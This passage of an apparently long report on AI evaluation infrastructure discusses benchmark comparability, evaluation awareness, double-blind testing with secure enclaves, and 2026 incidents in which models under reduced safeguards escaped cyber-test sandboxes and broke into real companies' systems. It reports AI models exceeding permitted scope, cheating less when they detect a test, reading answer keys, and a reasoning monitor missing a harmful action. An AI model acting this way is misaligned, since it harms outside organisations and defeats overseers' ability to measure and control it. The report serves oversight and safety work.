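| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool; reasoning apparently off |
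| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting answers |

Leaving out a small share of tasks can make scores hard to compare. A model that solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 80.1%. Its score on the full 500-task benchmark would be 76.4% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 81.0% if it solved them all. A rival that scores 79% on all 500 tasks could therefore be better or worse. This 4.6-point range is large compared with the 6 points that the best published score gained in the benchmark's last six months of regular use.

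Averaging more runs makes a score more reliable. At a success rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score due to chance is at most 1.8 points. Averaging 5 runs reduces this to at most 0.8 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to less than 0.4. Averaging does not raise the expected score if the company fixes the number of runs in advance. A company that instead stops running the test when it likes the average gets some of the false gain that comes from trying many versions.

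Other changes do raise scores. On AIME, a maths competition, OpenAI used a form of voting for its o1 model, which answered each question 64 times and was scored on its most common answer. OpenAI cut this to 8 answers for o3, then apparently dropped the voting for GPT-5 and gave the model software tools. The three headline scores therefore reflect different test methods as well as different models.

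These differences do not prove that anyone manipulated a result. In the hectic weeks before a launch, if three of ten planned runs fail for technical reasons, a company may report the other seven rather than delay. Models also improve in ways that make old settings unsuitable. But a company free to choose its settings will find it easier to justify the ones that favour its model. A single facility could remove that choice by fixing the settings in advance, and a federation could do so by agreement among its members.

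### Testing one model and releasing another

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena, but voters saw a different version from the one Meta released. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the test version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the released version to the platform and tightened its rules. A developer that wants an early score must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference.

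Safeguards can also make the tested model differ from the product. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined some requests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included such answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. If all tasks counted equally, the choice between these two methods could change a score like Artificial Analysis's by up to about 8 points.

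A customer needs results for the whole product, including the substitute model, while a test of dangerous abilities needs the version without safeguards. Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5, the unrestricted counterpart, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Whoever runs a test must record which system produced the answers and repeat at least part of the test after release to check that the company launched the same system.

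### When a model recognises the test

A developer can report everything honestly and still get a misleading score if the model behaves differently during a test. This can happen through evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested. It may then behave well because the test is about safety, or take risks because the consequences are not real. But detecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, so researchers need to measure the detection and its effect separately.

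One way to measure how well models recognize tests is to show them transcripts and ask which ones came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested scored higher than their predecessors.

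These results show how well a model can recognize a test when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it notices by itself. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The results also depend on the choice of transcripts, since every judging model found real conversations less test-like when a Claude model had written the replies.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic reported a significant rise with Claude Sonnet 5. A fall is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones by the internal activity of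 all six models it examined.

In its newest figures, Anthropic tries to connect a model's recognition of a test with its behaviour. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers do not know whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

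Experiments that change what a model believes can test this more directly. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took an environment that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If this is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 can easily recognise as a test would show it cheating at about a fifth of its real rate. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

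*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports an error in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

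The two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that the benchmark was about behaviour, so the model could work out what the testers wanted. If knowing a test's purpose matters more than knowing that it is a test, testers should worry most about scenarios with an obvious moral.

Testers cannot always correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires white-box access, which developers have and most outside testers lack. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

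### One standard environment or many

Models may recognise a test more easily if a central facility gives them all the same environment. The facility's designs could become familiar through published reports, logs or earlier runs. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and decrypted its answers. Repetition may also make a test easier to recognise. Willison noted that one test of Claude Haiku 4.5 used many similar variants of three scenarios, and that Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often said it recognised the scenarios.

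But variety alone does not seem to hide a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from six kinds of evaluation at OpenAI, including public and private ones, some using agents and others simple questions. The model identified at least 98.9% of each kind as tests, and mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Tests from twenty different testers would still be recognisable if they all contained clues like these.

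Realism helps more, at least for ordinary work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a coding assistant, using tasks from the institute's own use of the real one. Most models did no better than chance at telling the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. All the models they compared recognised the simulation more often when the tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. The environment was the same, so the task must have raised suspicion. A different environment would not remove that clue, though a model given the same task in real use might be just as suspicious.

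None of these experiments settles whether one environment is easier to recognise than many. Settling it would require testing several generations of models on two sets of environments with the same tasks and equal realism, one repeating a single design and the other varying it. For now, the evidence favours spending money on realism before variety. A well-funded central facility might be best at making environments realistic, and it could still build several. A federation would get little variety if all its members used the same software and left the same clues.

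Developers have the most realistic test material. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a newer model write the next reply. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 rewrote replies from its own past conversations, and a second copy of the model labelled only 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same rate as for real use. Outsiders can try this method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but estimates from WildChat of how often models misbehaved after release were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data.

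The method can also fail badly on particular behaviours. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The true figure was 35.2, and OpenAI attributes most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Rare dangers are even harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, so testers still need artificial scenarios to look for it.

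## How to test a secret model with secret questions

Every test requires the model and the questions to be on the same computer, but the developer wants to protect its weights and the tester wants to keep its questions out of training data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that the tester could keep its questions secret.

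Testers usually settle for a guarantee that the developer won't log their questions. A developer can give this guarantee in good faith and still break it, for instance if an engineer copies the wrong server records into a training set, and the tester would probably never find out.

### Questions that are dangerous in themselves

A leaked test question about weapons can do more harm than a leaked maths problem, because it may help someone build a weapon as well as spoil the test. The model's answers can be more dangerous than the questions. If a model correctly explains how to overcome an obstacle in making a nerve agent, the transcript is a set of instructions, and the tester has to guard it as closely as the question.

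The law also requires that only people with security clearance handle classified questions, and only on government-approved systems, so a tester cannot send them to an ordinary commercial server. This affects any test that uses the classified American cyber benchmark on a model that stays with its developer.

Unpatched software flaws are hazardous and expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that its chief executive, Chris Canal, said information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying twenty flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

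A purchased software flaw would not provide a lasting test. If the tester reports the flaw to the software's maker, the maker will publish a fix, and later models may learn about the flaw from it. If the tester keeps the flaw secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but a hacking model would be probing other people's software, and someone would still have to decide whom to tell about each flaw it found.

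### Four places to run the test

The simplest arrangement for the tester is to get a copy of the model's weights from the developer. The tester runs its questions in private and then deletes the copy, and the developer sees only the report. Anyone can already test an open-weight model this way. With a closed model, a break-in at the tester would expose the weights permanently, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in outside testing, including model theft and more ordinary failures such as stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after the test has ended.

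The tester can instead give the developer its questions and scoring instructions, and the developer runs them on its own machines and returns the results. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer sees the whole test. The tester also has to trust that the developer used the right model and reported every run. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research has proposed this as one way to test unfinished models during training, using a fixed set of tests. It could suit tests that a developer needs to repeat many times on versions it would never send out.

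Most outside testers use a third arrangement, where the developer hosts the model and the tester sends prompts through an API. Encrypting the prompts does not hide them from the developer, whose server has to decrypt them before the model can answer. A break-in at the developer could expose the questions, while one at the tester could expose the answer key, the transcripts and the login details. A thief with those login details could use an unreleased model until someone cancelled the account.

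Tests of agents can reveal even more to the developer, since everything the agent reads passes through the model. In one trial at AISI, an agent worked out the operator's full name, the institute's name and part of the layout of the institute's cloud systems.

The fourth arrangement uses a computer that neither side can look inside. The developer sends encrypted weights, the tester sends encrypted questions, and the machine decrypts both only in protected memory. It runs the test, releases the results both sides agreed to share, and erases everything else.

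| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the tester sees | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model moves to the tester | The report | The weights and all the answers | The weights and the questions, at the tester |
| The questions move to the developer | The questions and the answers | Whatever the developer returns | The questions, at the developer |
| The developer hosts the model | The prompts and the answers, but not the answer key | The answers | The prompts, at the developer; the answer key, transcripts and login details, at the tester |
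| Both meet in protected hardware | The results it is due under the agreement | The results it is due under the agreement | The weights and the questions together, if the protection fails |

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

The protected computer in the fourth arrangement is called a secure enclave. Normally, a company that rents out computers could read its customers' data, or run a different program from the one a customer requested and send back false results. In an enclave, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that no software, including the rental company's, can read.

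The customer still needs to know that the enclave is genuine and runs the right software. It finds out through remote attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Trask and colleagues describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
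2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is new.
4. The customer compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected. Ideally the source code is public, so that anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hashes.
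5. If everything matches, the customer sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

This protects one customer from the rental company, but a test has two customers, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both millionaires can inspect a short program that compares two numbers and prints only the name of the richer person. Once attestation shows that the enclave is running exactly that program, both can safely enter their figures.

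An AI test is harder because the software itself contains secrets. The developer does not want to show how it runs its model, and the tester may not want to show how it scores the answers, so each side can hide parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and nothing that could send data elsewhere. The tester can then approve code it cannot read, because that code cannot leak the questions.

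A double-blind test hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. The approved list protects the questions but does not prove that the weights belong to the model the developer named. A developer could load a more cautious version, and the tester would see only its answers.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for customers to check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. The enclave used for testing calculates a hash of the model's weights and publishes it with the test result in a public log. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they can check that its weights have the same hash. This would have exposed the difference between the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena and the one it released, if Meta had run both in enclaves.

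### Three trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for UK AISI's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent writing the code and getting both sides to approve it.

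Schnabl and colleagues measured computing costs more carefully. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave they rented from Amazon had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models, so they compressed the model to fit and ran it on an ordinary processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

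The method costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, according to the paper, but the paper's own prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure compares the two kinds of processor without the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. Compression also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so a test of dangerous knowledge run this way could make a model look safer than it is.

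In August 2026, Google and its partners announced the first double-blind test in which both sides had confidential material to protect. The audit institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are private, with prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

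Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google could not see the prompts or responses in either test.

| Trial | Model | Questions | Speed or cost | Companies the two sides had to trust |
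|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer files and run the test | AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | About 110 times slower than a GPU | Amazon |
| Google, AVERI, Singapore and others, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts | Under 5% slower, by Nvidia's figure | Google, Intel and Nvidia |

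The 5% figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of its H100 chip, and both OpenMined trials cite it. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version of their system to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Either cost would be affordable for a few thousand questions, but a fivefold increase would matter for agents that work for many hours.

### What the 2026 trial left to trust

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That claim depends on several assumptions. Reading the contents of an enclave would normally require help from both the company renting out the computer and the chip manufacturer, and customers rely on the two not working together. In this trial, Google owned the model, rented out the computer, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report.

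Some of Google's private code also went into the enclave without inspection or a check against the approved list, because running the model with only open-source components would have taken a great deal of extra engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's version of the operating system and get matching hashes. Using a rival's cloud and an independent attestation service would remove some of this dependence on Google, but Google would then have to trust its rival with encrypted weights.

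The model was also small. Google describes Flash-Lite as the cheapest and fastest model in its family, and it ran on a single H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB if each parameter takes up one byte, so it would need 13 of these chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of those exchanges could reveal secrets about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had concluded in January that confidential testing needed large gains in efficiency before it would be practical for frontier models. The August trial showed that the method works with real secrets, but its model was too small to show whether the method is practical for frontier models.

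Both tests consisted of prompts and answers. Testing an agent that attacks a simulated company requires putting the company's whole network inside the enclave, or connecting the enclave to it through an encrypted link that both sides have approved. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might make such tests safer, because the machine would stop if a model changed its own harness and the hashes no longer matched. But the chip calculates those hashes as software loads, so a later change could go unnoticed unless something keeps checking the software.

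A developer in a double-blind test cannot see the questions, so it cannot point out that one is broken or that the grader rejected a correct answer. OpenAI found many of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. Testers could hire a third party to check the questions beforehand, but they would then have to trust one more organisation with the questions.

Double-blind testing is possible but rare. Researchers know how to build the infrastructure, but they have not settled how much access each kind of test needs, and few organisations have done the engineering to fit enclaves into their normal work. According to Trask and colleagues, the slowest parts are now the legal agreements and the two sides' review of each other's code. Standard contracts and software that testers had already approved would save more time than faster chips. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software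 for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### One well-guarded store or several smaller ones

A government facility can afford guards, isolated networks and vetted staff that a small non-profit cannot, and it can spread the cost over every test it holds. But a thief who breaks in once can steal much more. Even a well-funded institute may not have finished securing its tests. On October 1, 2026, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its tests of dangerous abilities and on the work that remained.

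As calculated earlier, the expected share of ordinary secret questions that leak is the same whether one central store holds them all or twenty equally secure testers hold different ones. With hazardous material, the chance of any leak matters most, because a criminal may need only one unpatched flaw or one good set of instructions. That chance rises with every extra holder, so hazardous questions belong with very few organisations, as long as those organisations are much harder to break into than a typical tester. A breach at one of them would still be worse than a breach at a small tester, because the thief could take every flaw in the collection.

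Giving a central facility a copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft, because the developer keeps its own copy too. If a facility stored the weights of five companies' models, one attack could steal all five. The facility can avoid storing weights by testing models through an API, but the developers would then see the hazardous questions that a central facility is best placed to guard.

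Enclaves could ease this conflict, because neither side has to store the other's secret and the chip destroys its temporary key when the test ends. But a central facility and a federation would both depend on the same few chip manufacturers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, including some that give the processor false information about where data sits in memory. A serious flaw in a common chip would expose every tester that used it until the manufacturer issued a fix.

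Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which result to trust. This makes results harder to fake but a leak more likely. If each of two enclaves had an independent 5% chance of failing, an attacker could forge matching results only if both failed, a chance of 0.25%. The chance that at least one failed and leaked its contents would be almost 10%. The second enclave is worth having for an open-weight model and public questions, neither of which is secret, but for a closed model and a set of unpatched flaws, it would nearly double the risk of leaking both.

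## What happens when a shared test environment fails

In three sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems or acted against real people. OpenAI ran the first test environment itself, the private tester Irregular ran the second for four developers, and UK AISI ran the third. In all three, the testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so safety depended largely on the environment. Someone has to build such an environment, set its outside connections, check those settings before a run and monitor the run.

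### An environment OpenAI ran itself

In July, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with no direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI had checked the environment before using it but did not monitor the evaluations closely enough. It already had monitors that read models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that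 its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Staff had also seen warning signs. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious the problem was. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

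The design of the test also contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now wants models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

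### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's environment and entered the real systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In the most serious, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

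Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment had a working connection. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" and said that neither company knew about the connection. Neither had fully checked the routes to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

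The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The additional incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

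Other customers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at a company it did not name. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* cautioned that Meta had not released a full incident report. On September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular says it notified the developers involved, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

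In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular replied that all these disclosures concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its engineers had chosen a fictional company name without noticing that a real domain used it. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. The work is also rushed, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations.

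Irregular's explanation does not fully match that of Anthropic, which says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The duplicated name accounts for only one of the three, but all three involved the open internet connection. Withdrawing one scenario would therefore have left much of the danger.

Irregular went further by cutting off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to agree on each test's set-up with its customers in writing, recheck fictional names before every run, and have people review more of what the models do.

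Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

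- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since models that cannot reach the intended target tend to look for another one.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of only describing the environment. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open by mistake.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

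In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A better-sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but the models would still have had these tendencies.

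### UK AISI's own case

UK AISI deliberately gave its test environment internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. This was its standard practice in cyber tests at the time. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

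No agent broke out of the institute's sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm. It admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. In the worst case, an agent targeted a public open-source software project and a human maintainer stopped it.

The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Its instructions did not tell the agents how they could use the connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to leave the permitted scope to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

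UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test itself. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests before resuming most of the work.

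| | OpenAI's environment | Irregular's environment | UK AISI's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | No direct access | None, as the developers understood it | Open |
| What went wrong | The isolation failed | The connection was open by mistake | Agents misused permitted access |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the target | Anthropic, a customer | UK AISI |
| Time from the first known event to a full investigation | About eight weeks | About six months | Three days |

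### Common-mode failure

Irregular's case differs from the other two because one fault affected several developers. Suppose three developers each use a test environment with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the environments fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the developers share one environment, both chances are 10%.

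Environments in separate places may still share a component, such as the same isolation software. Suppose this component has a 5% chance of failing, and each environment's own faults bring its total risk of failure to 10%.

| Arrangement | At least one developer affected | All three affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent environments | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Three environments with a common part | 19.2% | 5.0% | 0.3 |
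| One shared environment | 10% | 10% | 0.3 |

The average number of developers affected is the same in every row. Sharing makes failures rarer, but each one affects more developers, so the choice depends on whether three failures at once are worse than three at different times. The two may be about equally bad for the outside companies whose systems the models enter, but simultaneous failures are worse for the testing system because nobody can continue testing. If one facility tested every developer's models and needed two months for repairs, as UK AISI did, the riskiest tests would stop across the industry. Developers would have to delay their releases or go ahead without the results.

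A shared facility would need a failure risk of 0.1%, rather than the original 10%, to make a total breakdown as unlikely as it is with three independent environments. It would have more money for checks than three small ones, but checks can share a fault as well. Anthropic took monitors that read a model's reasoning and tested them on transcripts of its incidents. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model and the monitor were two layers of defence, but they shared the same error. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions before they run, catch such behaviour reliably.

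A shared test environment is easier to repair. Once Anthropic had found the problem, Irregular could fix its environment for all its customers and warn the others within days. If there had been four separate contractors, each would have had to find the fault in its own environment. However, a public warning can also reach people who use separate environments, as OpenAI's disclosure did.

### When everyone relies on the same wrong score

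The same arithmetic applies when a test gives the wrong answer. If every developer relies on one test with a 10% chance of seriously understating a model's abilities, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misled, and they have no second score to compare against. With three independent tests, each with the same 10% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%.

A shared error is easiest to miss when it affects every model equally. Suppose three models would score 45%, 55% and 62% on a sound test, and developers add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. A fault that lowers every score by 15 points would produce 30%, 40% and 47%. The ranking would still be correct, but the two models that need extra safeguards would score below the threshold and appear not to need them. A shared test can therefore still be good for comparing models when it is no longer safe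 to use for release decisions.

Some of the faults of 2026 could have made a model seem less capable than it was. UK AISI's faulty prompts, for example, could have led a more cautious agent to give up on a task it could solve. The opposite error occurred when Frontier Security, an American testing firm, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI's benchmark software. ComplexDiscovery reports that the network settings let the model reach the published answer key, which it read instead of solving the task.

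Rerunning some tests in an environment that another team built with different software would guard against errors in the shared one. For dangerous agents, however, each additional environment is another place from which a model might reach the outside world. Second environments are therefore easier to justify for tests in which the model only answers questions and has no tools with which to do harm.

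### What the incidents show about each arrangement

When a developer runs its own safety tests, a failure can spread into the company's other systems. In OpenAI's case, the models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. Isolating the evaluation machines reduces this risk. Anthropic said its cyber evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

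Testing by a contractor also divides responsibility. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular set up the machines, and each needed to know what the other had done. A contract could name the party that must check the connection before every run. It would help if the other party repeated the check, since this takes much less work than investigating a breach.

UK AISI controlled both the instructions and the network, so it had no such gap, and it found its problem fastest. But it had chosen the open connection itself, a poor decision about risk that public ownership did not prevent. Developers that supplied models had no say in the details unless they asked. OpenAI has since said it will review how it agrees scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers.

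Physical separation offers stronger protection than any of these environments had. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of nuclear safety systems, told Booth that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. A developer can isolate its own model in the same way. A contractor or government facility would need a copy of the weights on site, which developers have been unwilling to provide. Using an API instead requires leaving at least one connection open.

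The strongest common finding is that monitoring was weak. OpenAI left its best monitors off these evaluations, Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards, and UK AISI depended on general network alerts. All three had treated the test environment as safe, although it was where they ran capable models with the fewest safeguards. All three have since adopted live monitoring, which suggests that it should be a minimum requirement no matter who runs the test.

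The incidents cannot show which arrangement fails least often. The problems at four developers that used Irregular seem to stem largely from one contractor's set-up, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The rates are also not comparable, because UK AISI's 10 out of 122 runs come from a single challenge with the internet deliberately switched on, while Anthropic's six out of 141,006 come from a review of many different tests. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents, so some of the difference between testers may reflect which models they ran.

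A clean record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many tests. METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. Even after running 20 independent environments without a failure, a tester could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 14% for each at the usual 95% confidence level.

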